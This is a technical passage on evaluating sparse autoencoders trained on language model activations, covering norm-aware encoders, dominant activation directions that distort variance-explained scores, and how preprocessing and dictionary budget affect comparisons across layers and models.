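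They trained sparse autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens, 65,536 latents and an average of 80 active latents per token. The sparsity rule, BatchTopK, keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, so tokens with large activation norms can use more latents and leave fewer for tokens with small norms. The last column below shows a design with α fixed at 0 that saves each token's norm and restores it after decoding.

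| | Standard | One shared α | α per latent | α = 0, norm saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Single-latent probing accuracy | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 | 0.783 |
| Probing accuracy on sentiment | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Variance explained, longest quarter of tokens | −184 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| α | 1 (fixed) | 0.258 | 0.076 (mean) | 0 (fixed) |

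The variance explained, the probing accuracy over all eight datasets and the learned α in the first three columns are averages over three training runs. The other figures come from single runs.

At equal reconstruction, the cosine SAE's best single latents predicted the answers to questions about the text much more accurately than the standard SAE's. Most of the improvement came from latents with no match in the standard SAE. Naihin and Stambler matched 8,661 latents between the two SAEs, and using only those shrank the gap in one run from 14.9 points to 2.0. Among the standard SAE's unmatched latents, 86% of activations were on the quarter of tokens with the longest input vectors, so these latents seem to respond mainly to length.

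The gain is smaller elsewhere. In shorter runs it averaged 5.3 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 11.7 on the 4B model and 9.2 on the 8B model, and it was 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B. The cosine SAEs' latents were also no easier to describe. In both the standard and cosine SAEs, a language model could write descriptions that predicted the activations of about 20% of latents.

The two kinds of SAE also scored about the same when spliced into the model, both about 0.985 on a scale where 1 means that the output distribution doesn't change. So the cosine encoder finds latents that match human concepts better, but it doesn't preserve more of what the model computes. This is evidence about how to choose latents, and only indirectly about whether the model uses norms.

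Dividing each token's squared error by its squared norm, which is roughly the weighting that per-token normalisation gives, raised the standard SAE's probing accuracy only from 0.530 to 0.536 in a shorter run, against 0.648 for the cosine encoder. An SAE trained on normalised activations also computes its scores from them, so it may get some of the cosine encoder's benefit that way, but not from weighting tokens equally in the loss.

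### The standard SAE on the longest tokens

On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals, and its explained variance was −184. A separately trained SAE from the SAEBench suite had an explained variance of −136, so the failure was not limited to one training run.

The size of the failure is harder to accept. A reconstruction 9.5 times as long as the original has an error at least 8.5 times as long, so its squared error is at least 72 times the original's squared norm. If this happened on the longest quarter of tokens, the total squared error would be at least 18 times the site's variance, and the SAE could not explain 77% of the variance overall. Naihin and Stambler attribute the difference to the small variance within the longest quarter, but this calculation doesn't depend on that variance. The two scores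 probably come from different tokens or different ways of averaging. The standard SAE does seem to do badly on long tokens, but −184 is not a reliable measure of how badly.

### What the learned exponent shows

In both versions, α started at 0 and could have risen to 1 during training. The shared α settled at about 0.26 at layers 18 and 27 and at 0.025 at layer 9. In the version with a separate α for each latent, none went above 0.5. With α = 0.26, if one token's activation is 30 times as long as another's in the same direction, its score is about 2.4 times as high. With an inner product, it would be 30 times as high. Naihin and Stambler interpret these results as the optimiser favouring direction over magnitude.

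But α did not settle at 0 either, and training collapsed when it was fixed at 0. In a short run at layer 27, an SAE with pure cosine scores (α = 0) explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its latents were dead. Cosines are at most 1 and decoder columns have length 1, so about 80 active latents can sum to a vector of length at most about 80, while the activations at that layer have a norm of about 407. A single learned constant that enlarged all scores raised explained variance only to 45%.

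The SAE needed the norm to reconstruct its target, so this collapse is not evidence that the model uses the norm. When the researchers saved each token's norm and restored it afterwards, α = 0 worked about as well as the other designs. In another variant, they measured the error after normalisation, and α became about −0.4. So α depends heavily on which error the SAE is trained to minimise, and its value is little evidence of what information later layers use.

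The sentiment dataset gives better evidence that norms carry information. It was the only one of the eight datasets on which the standard SAE beat the SAE with a separate α for each latent. The SAE with a shared α did slightly better than the standard one, and the SAE with no norm in its scores had the lowest accuracy, 0.795. Among the three cosine designs, accuracy rises with the amount of norm in the score. These are single runs, but we would expect this pattern if an activation's norm carries information about sentiment, which the model may or may not use.

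Naihin and Stambler also report that cosine's advantage disappears in deep layers of models with LayerNorm. They removed one latent's direction at a time and checked whether cosine or inner product better predicted how much the output changed. In Pythia-2.8B, cosine was the better predictor for nearly all latents at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. In Qwen3-8B, that share rose from about 44% at layer 9 to 78% at layer 27. They suggest that LayerNorm lets information about the norm through because it subtracts the mean. How this would happen is unclear, because LayerNorm also gives the same output for x and 2x. They say they have not tested this explanation directly, so the exception remains unexplained.

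### Why the skip connection makes length matter

Suppose an activation x has norm 100 and the next sublayer adds an output of length 30 at right angles to it. This turns the residual stream by 17° (tan 17° ≈ 0.3). If an SAE reconstructs x with the right direction but half the length, the sublayer receives the same normalised vector and adds the same output, but the stream now turns by 31°. The norm of x therefore affects the input to the following sublayer, even though normalisation removes it from the input to this one.

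This is the skip-connection argument, named after the path that carries the stream around each sublayer. Csordás and colleagues apply it to depth, arguing that before training, later layers are less able to change the stream's direction because the stream has been growing. Figliolia and Millidge hypothesise that deviations caused by differences in norm accumulate over the layers. When they built networks whose updates don't depend on the norm, the directions in the stream spread out less. That fits the hypothesis, but they changed the architecture, so the result doesn't show how much the effect matters in an ordinary model.

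We can work out the size of the effect. Suppose an SAE reconstructs x as (1 + ε)x, with the right direction and a relative error ε in length. Let y be the stream at some later point in the intact model, and φ the angle between x and y. If the layers in between add the same outputs as before, the stream becomes y + εx. Only the part of εx at right angles to y changes y's direction, so to first order

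change in direction ≈ |ε| · (‖x‖ ÷ ‖y‖) · sin φ

An error of the same length at right angles to y would change the direction of y by |ε| · ‖x‖ ÷ ‖y‖, so a norm error changes it sin φ times as much. For small errors, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change in direction, which gives the last column.

| Angle the stream has turned since the site | Norm error compared with sideways error | The same, in KL divergence |
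|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |

The calculation ignores how later layers respond to the changed direction, which could amplify the error or correct it. It explains why Naihin and Stambler found a smaller effect of the norm at deeper layers, since fewer layers remain to turn the stream before the output. The angle also depends on which layers come after the site. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that updates are nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle layers, while later updates are smaller relative to the stream and point more nearly along it. The middle layers therefore turn the stream more per unit of added length.

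### Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2

If differences in activation length between tokens were important, replacing normalisation with a fixed constant should do serious damage. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced each token's standard deviation with a fixed average in every LayerNorm of the four GPT-2 models. They kept the subtraction of the mean, the learned gain and the bias. Removing all the normalisations at once broke the models, so they removed one at a time and fine-tuned for 300 to 800 steps in total. They also added a penalty that pushed tokens towards equal standard deviations at the final normalisation.

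In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) instead faded out the normalisations together. In one version, they left the final normalisation in place. The table gives the next-token loss in nats on held-out web text.

| GPT-2 model | Fine-tuned, normalisation kept | All removed (Baroni et al.) | All but the final one removed (Kanavalau et al.) | All removed (Kanavalau et al.) |
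|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing all normalisation raises the loss by between about zero and 0.07 nats. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The one bad failure was on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, where GPT-2 XL without normalisation had a mean loss of 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's. A handful of sequences caused the high mean, so normalisation may still protect a model against rare extreme inputs.

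These results support the direction view in one respect, because the models can work without large differences in activation norm. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm grows from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer. In the version without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500, as other tokens' norms do. The share of attention heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token falls only from 55% to 45%, so most of this attention pattern doesn't depend on the token's extreme norm.

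But fine-tuning changed these models so that they could work with nearly equal norms. An SAE's reconstruction goes into a model that hasn't had this training, so errors in norm could still matter there.

The original models do use the length of an activation in at least one place. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP have large outputs that change all the logits (the scores from which the model computes probabilities) by about the same amount. These "confidence neurons" lengthen the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activation of any of the top three with its average raised the loss, but doing the same in the model without normalisation had no effect. That model was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original.

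A norm error just before the last MLP would change how much a confidence neuron lowers the logits. If the stream has length 100 and the neuron adds 50 at right angles, the final normalisation lowers the logits from the original stream by 11%. If an SAE has halved the stream's length, the same neuron lowers them by 29%. A related error arises when researchers estimate an attention head's direct effect on the logits while holding the final norm fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that such estimates in GPT-2 Small were off by 49% of the true effect on average.

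### Which norm errors are harmless

A norm error is harmless to the next sublayer that reads the stream. It is also harmless at the end of the last layer, where only the final normalisation follows. Kanavalau and colleagues prove the second case, ignoring the tiny constant that stabilises the division in the normalisation.

Between those two points, the harm from norm errors depends on how much the residual stream changes direction after the site. For an SAE one MLP before the end, the harm is probably small, apart from the effect on confidence. For an SAE in an early layer, norm errors could do almost as much damage as errors in direction, because the stream's direction may have changed a lot by the time the model makes its prediction.

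An error in norm does the most damage when later layers cancel most of the activation. Suppose a first token of norm 3,600 returns to 500 because later layers subtract 3,100 along its direction. An SAE that reconstructs it 10% too short gives 3,240. The next sublayer still gets the same normalized input, but if the later layers still subtract 3,100, only 140 is left instead of 500. If the reconstruction were 10% too long, 860 would be left. Csordás and colleagues found that updates in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tend to point against the residual stream, which suggests that milder cases are common, at least in that model.

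At any site, a developer can splice in the SAE's reconstructions twice, once unchanged and once with each token's original norm restored. The difference in delta loss shows how much the wrong norms increase the loss.

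## Does the choice of scale change which layer or model looks best?

The four ways of comparing SAEs give scores in different units, and they often rank layers and models differently. The most thorough evidence comes from Delisle and Tan, who trained SAEs on ten language models and also scored SAEs released by other groups. In their results, the layer or model with the lowest FVU sometimes has the highest error on another scale, usually because a single direction accounts for most of the variance.

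### One direction can hold nearly all the variance

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) found that in many models, very few activations are far larger than the rest, in some cases 100,000 times larger. These activations hardly change with the input and act as bias terms that the model needs. Attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them.

Even if these tokens are rare, they can dominate the variance of a whole site. Suppose a fraction p of the tokens lie a distance D from the others, always in the same direction. They add p(1 − p)D² to the variance. If one token in 100 lies 100 units away, and the other tokens have a variance of 1 between them, the added variance is

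0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99

so one direction holds 99% of the total. Dividing every activation by a constant shrinks the 99 and the 1 by the same factor, which leaves the 99% unchanged. Subtracting the site's mean doesn't help either, because variance is a distance from the mean to begin with. FVU is therefore safe against differences in overall scale between layers but not against a dominant direction.

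Delisle and Tan's content FVU leaves that direction out. If w is its share of the variance, FVU splits into two parts:

FVU = w · (FVU along the dominant direction) + (1 − w) · (content FVU)

Their SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, and errors along it make up less than 0.3% of the total error. So, to a good approximation,

content FVU ≈ FVU ÷ (1 − w)

and the measured values agreed with this to within 0.2%. If w is 0.99, an SAE with an FVU of 0.003 has missed 30% of the variance in all the other directions.

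Leaving a direction out is unfair to the SAE if that direction carries information about the text. Delisle and Tan tested this by replacing each activation's component along the direction with an average. With the overall average, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the direction does affect their predictions. But with the average for the token's position in the passage, the loss stayed at 3.93 and 2.60. In these two models, the direction carries almost nothing that position alone doesn't predict, and an SAE can get most of its variance explained from it without representing the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and was still 4.44 with the average for the position.

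Delisle and Tan's SAEs are small. Each is a TopK SAE with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as activation coordinates, trained on middle-layer activations from 5 million tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE. For language models, Delisle and Tan used only Wikipedia text, in passages of at most 128 tokens. Their paper is also a recent preprint. The errors would probably differ in size for larger SAEs, but the formula for content FVU should still hold as long as the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction well.

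### Layers that change places

Delisle and Tan scored 44 released SAEs on up to 100,000 tokens each. They excluded start, end and padding tokens from the scores. Three of the SAEs come from Gemma Scope, have 16,384 latents each, and take the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B as input.

| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | L0 | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 114 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| 21 | 127 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
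| 35 | 122 | 0.251 | 0.263 |

Layer 21 has the lowest error by FVU and the highest by content FVU. It also has the highest L0 (number of active latents), which should lower its error, so the differences in L0 can't explain its high content FVU. By the formula above, the dominant direction holds about 36% of the variance at layer 21 and 4% to 5% at the other two layers. The SAEs with 131,072 latents show the same pattern, with layer 21 about level with layer 9 by FVU (0.146 and 0.147) but much worse by content FVU (0.227 and 0.152).

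I would be more careful with this reversal than with one in GPT-2. A direction that has 36% of the variance after the special tokens are removed may well carry information about the text, in which case 0.181 would be the fairer score for layer 21.

The effect is larger in Gemma Scope 2, where content FVU is typically 2.1 times FVU. For Gemma 3 1B, with 65,536 latents and about 60 active, layer 13 has a lower FVU than layer 22 (0.113 against 0.171) but a higher content FVU (0.248 against 0.232). In Gemma 2 2B, with 72 to 82 active latents, layers 6, 12 and 22 keep their order, but the gap between layers 12 and 22 nearly closes. Their FVUs are 0.206 and 0.248, and their content FVUs are 0.257 and 0.259. The Llama Scope layers also keep their order, because no direction dominates and content FVU is at most 5.5% higher than FVU.

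A dominant direction can also change the shape of a plot of error against depth. In Pythia-160M, the direction's share of the variance is 5% at the embeddings, 59% at layer 2, 93% at layer 4 and 45% at layer 10. Suppose an SAE at each of these points left 15% of the remaining variance unexplained. FVU would then be 0.14 at the embeddings, 0.06 at layer 2, 0.01 at layer 4 and 0.08 at layer 10, so layer 4 would look more than ten times easier to reconstruct than the embeddings. The dominance comes from training, since in copies of the model with random weights the direction of greatest variance accounts for only 4% to 5% of the variance at every layer. Once the dominant direction is removed from the trained model, the next-largest never accounts for more than about 15% of the remaining variance, which suggests that removing one direction is enough, at least in this model.

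Delta loss and variance explained can also rank layers differently. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. Variance explained is high at nearly every layer, but the model's performance with the SAE spliced in gets markedly worse in layers 2 to 4 and then gradually recovers. This happens at both the residual stream and the MLP outputs. They suggest that these layers mix features more strongly, which would make the features harder to reconstruct. A dominant direction may instead emerge there, as it does in the early layers of Pythia-160M, and keep variance explained high while the SAE reconstructs everything else less well. Measuring content FVU for the same SAEs could distinguish the two explanations.

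In Qwen3-1.7B, splicing did more damage at the attention outputs than at the residual stream, whereas Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 had their highest delta loss at the residual stream.

### Models that change places

The next table compares Delisle and Tan's SAEs for nine of their models, in order of FVU. The two error scores come from 200,000 tokens of test text, so they differ slightly from those in the earlier table on per-token normalisation. Delta loss comes from one training run and about 18,000 predictions per model.

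| Model | Share of variance in the dominant direction | FVU | Content FVU | Delta loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
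| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the lowest FVU by a factor of 12 but also the highest content FVU. Its dominant direction accounts for all but 0.11% of the variance, so failing to reconstruct a third of the remainder adds only 0.33 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.0004 to FVU.

The best model depends on the measure. Qwen-2.5-7B is best by FVU, Pythia-70M by content FVU, and Gemma 2 9B by delta loss, although Gemma's lead over GPT-2 is far too small to be meaningful. Gemma 2 9B is also the worst of the nine models by FVU, and Pythia-70M is second worst by delta loss.

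Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Calculated from the table, it is −0.33 between FVU and content FVU, −0.08 between FVU and delta loss, and 0.15 between content FVU and delta loss. With only nine models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. Content FVU corrects a distortion in FVU, but these results don't show that it predicts how much an SAE harms different models any better than FVU does. Delta loss is also an imperfect measure of that harm, because the models' losses without an SAE range from 2.5 to 4.5.

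The table also covers only one layer per model. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounts for 93% of the variance at layer 12 and 11% at the last layer, so a comparison near the output could rank the same nine models in yet another order.

### Which tokens enter the average

If a few tokens create the dominant direction, the score depends on whether the researcher counts them. Delisle and Tan dropped the first token of each passage and recomputed the direction of greatest variance. The share of variance along that direction fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma 2 2B, dropping the first token lowered the share from 77% to 67%, and dropping every special token lowered it to 15%.

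Dropping the first position can have different effects even on the same model. Llama normally starts each passage with a begin-of-text token, and dropping the first position then leaves 3% of the variance in one direction. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without that token, dropping the first position left 91%.

Filtering by norm excludes high-norm tokens without requiring their positions to be known. When Delisle and Tan scored their standard SAEs only on tokens of at most ten times the median norm, FVU rose from 0.0004 to 0.014 in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.0043 to 0.094 in GPT-2, from 0.009 to 0.129 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.044 to 0.174 in Gemma 2 2B. The four models stayed in the same order, but the ratio of Gemma's FVU to Qwen's fell from 110 to 13.

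GPT-2's 0.094 is still well below its content FVU of 0.136 on the same tokens, even though the long tokens are gone. The reason is the mean in the denominator, which Delisle and Tan take over all the training activations, long ones included. In the notation used earlier, the long tokens pull the mean a distance pD away from the ordinary ones, which adds p²D² to every ordinary token's squared distance from it. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens are long and the dominant direction holds about 31 times the variance of all the others together. The shift therefore adds

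(0.014 ÷ 0.986) × 31 ≈ 0.44

of the remaining variance to the denominator, and 0.136 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 0.094, which is the measured score. So a researcher who drops long tokens should also recompute the mean without them.

#### Qwen Scope's unstated cutoff

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's release of SAEs for seven of its own models, filtered out activations with extremely large norms during training. The paper reports that these activations are most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence, but gives no cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm when they scored the SAEs for Qwen3-8B. The table shows FVU for the SAEs with 50 active latents. Cutoffs of 5 and 10 give almost the same scores.

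| Layer of Qwen3-8B | All tokens | Norm at most 5 × median | Norm at most 20 × median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 18 | 0.225 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| 30 | 0.074 | 0.284 | 0.074 |

On all tokens, layer 30 looks best, and layer 7 does worse than predicting the mean. With a cutoff at 5 times the median norm, layer 7 is the best of the three. At layers 7 and 18, every cutoff removes the same 0.8% of tokens. That is about one per 128-token passage, which fits the paper's remark about first tokens. At layer 30, the largest token norms are between 10 and 20 times the median, so a cutoff of 20 removes nothing and layer 30 looks best again. The same multiple of the median can therefore remove tokens at one layer and none at another. Both strict and loose cutoffs are in use. Jiralerspong and Bricken drop vectors above twice the median norm, while *Cross-Layer TopK* allows norms of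 up to 20 times the batch mean.

The unfiltered score can be misleading for the SAEs with 100 active latents. At layer 7, their FVU is higher than with 50 latents on all tokens (1.10) but lower on the filtered tokens (0.208). The extra latents reduce error on the kind of token the SAE was trained on and increase it on tokens that were left out of training.

Content FVU doesn't fix this, because it is stable only if the SAE reconstructs the long tokens well. On all tokens it is 178 at layer 7 and 21 at layer 18, because the SAE's errors on the long tokens spread into every other direction. At layer 30, where the SAE reconstructs those tokens well, content FVU is 0.295 on all tokens and 0.308 with the strict cutoff.

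#### Context length

Using longer passages can change FVU, even with the same SAE and no tokens dropped. Delisle and Tan scored a released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and 32 active, on 100,000 tokens in passages of three lengths.

| Tokens per passage | Share of variance in the dominant direction | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 67% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
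| 2,049 | 33% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

FVU rises fivefold, which would normally suggest a much worse SAE, but content FVU falls by 8%. We would expect this pattern if each passage had about the same number of long tokens, whatever its length. At 128 tokens, the dominant direction holds 7.1 times as much variance as the rest. If long tokens became rarer in proportion to passage length, that ratio would fall to 1.8 at 512 tokens and 0.44 at 2,049. The direction would then hold 64% and 31% of the variance, close to the measured 67% and 33%.

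This makes it risky to compare published FVUs from different evaluations. Gemma Scope's FVUs come from sequences of 1,024 tokens without the special tokens, while Delisle and Tan's come from passages of at most 128 tokens with most special tokens included. Because Delisle and Tan's passages are short, one direction also dominates more than it would in long documents.

#### One dictionary, two spaces

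Per-token normalisation also reduces the influence of tokens with long activation vectors, without dropping any tokens. Delisle and Tan scored one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries in the model's own units and again after normalisation. Gao and colleagues had trained it on normalised activations. Content FVU was 10.9 times FVU in the model's units and 1.03 times FVU after normalisation. By the formula above, one direction holds about 91% of the variance in the model's units and 3% after normalisation. If content FVU were about the same in both, the SAE's FVU would be roughly ten times as high after normalisation as before. A GPT-2 dictionary scored one way therefore can't be ranked against a Pythia dictionary scored the other way.

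### Retraining on each scale

The comparisons so far scored the same SAEs in different ways, but preprocessing changes the SAEs themselves. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs trained with and without per-token normalisation as part of a larger test of preprocessing methods on the same four models, again with scores in the models' own units. "Coordinate normalisation" is the per-token method from that comparison, and "unit norm" is the same method without subtracting the mean of the token's coordinates. "Norm filtering" excludes from training any activations longer than ten times the median length.

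They also tried subtracting each activation's component along the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This requires saving one number per token, so the version in the table has 63 active latents instead of 64.

Each cell gives content FVU, then the model's loss with the reconstruction in place. Unit norm has results for only two models.

| Training | Numbers per token | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma 2 2B |
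|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 | 0.137 / 4.114 | 0.221 / 3.196 | 0.323 / 2.505 | 0.198 / 3.042 |
| Unit norm | 65 | 0.138 / 4.129 | 0.222 / 3.193 | – | – |
| Coordinate normalisation | 66 | 0.138 / 4.129 | 0.222 / 3.201 | 0.474 / 2.656 | 0.195 / 3.038 |
| Norm filtering | 64 | 76.9 / 5.320 | 1.85 / 3.504 | 253 / 2.866 | 24.3 / 3.769 |
| Whitening | 64 | 0.134 / 4.136 | 0.218 / 3.202 | 0.196 / 2.465 | 0.200 / 3.041 |
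| Dominant direction removed | 64 | 0.134 / 4.116 | 0.219 / 3.184 | 0.202 / 2.465 | 0.195 / 3.036 |

Norm filtering fails on the long tokens in every model, as expected from the earlier GPT-2 result. In Qwen-2.5-7B it does worse than the standard SAE even on ordinary tokens, with a content FVU of 0.34 compared with 0.28. The other methods differ very little outside Qwen. In GPT-2, for example, they are all within 0.022 nats of one another.

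In Qwen, content FVU ranks the five methods in the same order as model loss, but FVU doesn't. Whitening more than doubled Qwen's FVU and has a worse FVU than coordinate normalisation, yet it lowered the loss by 0.04 nats while coordinate normalisation raised it by 0.15. The pattern is closer to the opposite in GPT-2, where whitening gave a slightly better content FVU than the standard SAE but a worse FVU and a higher loss. Content FVU therefore seems most useful where one direction holds almost all the variance, as in Qwen, and I wouldn't use it alone to choose between training methods elsewhere.

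Removing the dominant direction probably helps because a standard SAE uses so many of its active latents to represent that direction. On long tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents have directions that partly overlap with the dominant one, so almost none are left for anything else. Removing the direction frees those latents and requires saving only one number.

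This also changes how the models compare. With 64 latents plus the saved number, Qwen's content FVU on the larger test set falls from 0.330 to 0.218, which moves it from last to sixth of the nine models. Its delta loss falls by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065, which moves it from sixth to first. The other models' delta losses fall by 0.6% to 11%.

Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. They found that giving each set its own scale did not make the most important latents more reproducible, with only 2% to 3% of the top 50 recurring in another training run. Removing the dominant direction from both sets raised that share to between 83% and 93%.

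## Does a difference that remains after rescaling belong to the layer or to the dictionary?

Two sites can still differ in FVU after a researcher has dealt with scale, set aside any dominant direction and dropped tokens by the same rule at both. One explanation is that the site with higher FVU is harder to describe sparsely, because its activations combine more features per token or contain more noise. The other is that its dictionary had too few latents, too few active latents per token or too little training. Both can be true, and one SAE per site isn't enough to tell them apart.

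### Larger models need larger dictionaries

The best-known evidence on model size comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture. Every SAE in this comparison had 32 active latents and was trained on activations normalised per token. In the conference version of their paper, they plot models from about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute up to GPT-4 itself. The dictionaries have on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 latents, and the normalised errors range from roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

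A larger model needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents lowered its error more slowly. Gao and colleagues call this a worse exponent but give no fitted value for how the exponent changes with model size. Two of their other fits allow a rough comparison. If the error falls as n^(−b), where n is the number of latents, halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as many latents. That is about 14 times as many for GPT-2 small, where b is about 0.26, and about 70 times as many for GPT-4, where their formula gives b = 0.16 at 32 active latents.

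Only part of the SAE error on GPT-4 shrinks as the dictionary grows. The formula's second term doesn't, and at 32 active latents it is about 0.20, nearly half of the total error of 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of which may be close to noise. When they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with 768 coordinates, the exponent b was only 0.04, so halving the error would take about 34 million times as many latents. A noisy site and a site with an undersized dictionary can therefore have the same error in one run, but the noisy site's error should fall more slowly as the dictionaries grow.

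Gao and colleagues expected GPT-4 to need many latents because its broad capabilities suggest many features. However, they kept 32 active latents for every model, and larger models usually have wider activations. The result could therefore also reflect having fewer active latents relative to the model's width.

Delisle and Tan later found a similar rise in the Pythia models, where content FVU increased with each step in model size, from 0.116 at 70 million parameters to 0.282 at 6.9 billion. But every SAE had 64 active latents, which is 12.5% of the smallest model's width and 1.6% of the largest's. Delisle and Tan also trained every SAE for 20,000 batches of 4,096 activations, while Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for convergence in GPT-2 small grow as about n^0.6, where n is the number of latents. By that rule, the largest Pythia dictionary, with eight times as many latents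 as the smallest, needed about 3.5 times as much training, so some of the rise may be due to undertraining.

The rise is also not universal. Gemma 2 2B and 9B have almost the same content FVU, though the larger model's activations are about 1.6 times as wide.

### Depth trends that norms do not explain

An undated post, *Initial experiments with training Multi-Layer Sparse Autoencoders*, reports an early comparison across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. Its author trained SAEs on each layer's MLP output, using simple stories as text and eight L1 coefficients per layer, and plotted FVU against L0. At a given L0, error was highest in the middle layers and lowest in the early and final layers. Average norms also rose and then fell across the layers, so scale could explain part of the pattern, but the late layers had larger norms than the early ones and about equally good curves. The author guessed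 that layers differ in how many features they contain, and called this highly speculative.

Scale is an even weaker explanation than the post suggests. Larger activations have the same effect as a smaller L1 coefficient, so a sweep over coefficients should trace the same curve of FVU against L0 at any scale. Norms could change the curve only through settings held fixed during the sweep, such as the learning rate. Gao and colleagues normalised every token and still found the hump, with error on GPT-2 small's sublayer outputs peaking around layer 6. The hump therefore probably reflects something other than norms, although the best learning rate in their sweep also varied between layers by up to a factor of two.

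In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, error follows a different pattern across layers. Gao and colleagues found that it was lowest in early layers, rose through most of the network, and dropped at the end. Bloom's SAEs show the same pattern, and their unequal L0 doesn't explain it. Their error rises through most of the network even though L0 mostly rises too. At layer 11, variance explained recovers to 93.3% with only 59 active latents, compared with 92.1% at layer 9 with 71.

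*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) trains TopK SAEs with the same budget, 3,072 latents with 16 active, at each of ten points in a transformer that models patients' medical histories. Variance explained is almost perfect at the input, lowest at layer 6, and partly recovers afterwards, and the pattern repeats on two datasets. The paper interprets layer 6 as having the most distributed representations "under this SAE dictionary". That qualification is right because a different L0 could change how far variance explained drops.

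Llama 3.1 8B does not follow the GPT-2 pattern. He et al. plot results for SAEs with 8 and 32 times as many latents as coordinates at layers 7, 15 and 23. Their explained variance, computed without subtracting the mean, is between 0.64 and 0.71 at layer 7 and between 0.68 and 0.76 at layer 23. Despite the higher range at layer 23, the model's loss rises more there, by at least 0.30 nats compared with at most 0.21 at layer 7.

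Part of a depth trend can come from the architecture and the text rather than from what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. All the SAEs had 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as coordinates. Reconstruction error tended to fall with depth in both the trained and randomised models. It rose with depth only in a control that fed the trained model fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding. If a randomised copy shows the same gap between two layers, training probably didn't cause the gap.

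Randomised copies of a model are less useful for judging whether an SAE is good. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs on a trained Pythia model generally scored much higher on their tests than SAEs on a randomly initialised one, but they caution that most of these tests are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

### There is no neutral budget

Before attributing a difference to the layer, a researcher has to give both dictionaries an equal budget, and "equal" can be defined in several ways. The table shows what four of these definitions require for Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 coordinates, and Pythia-6.9B, whose activations have 4,096.

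| What the researcher matches | Pythia-70M | Pythia-6.9B | What then differs |
|---|---|---|---|
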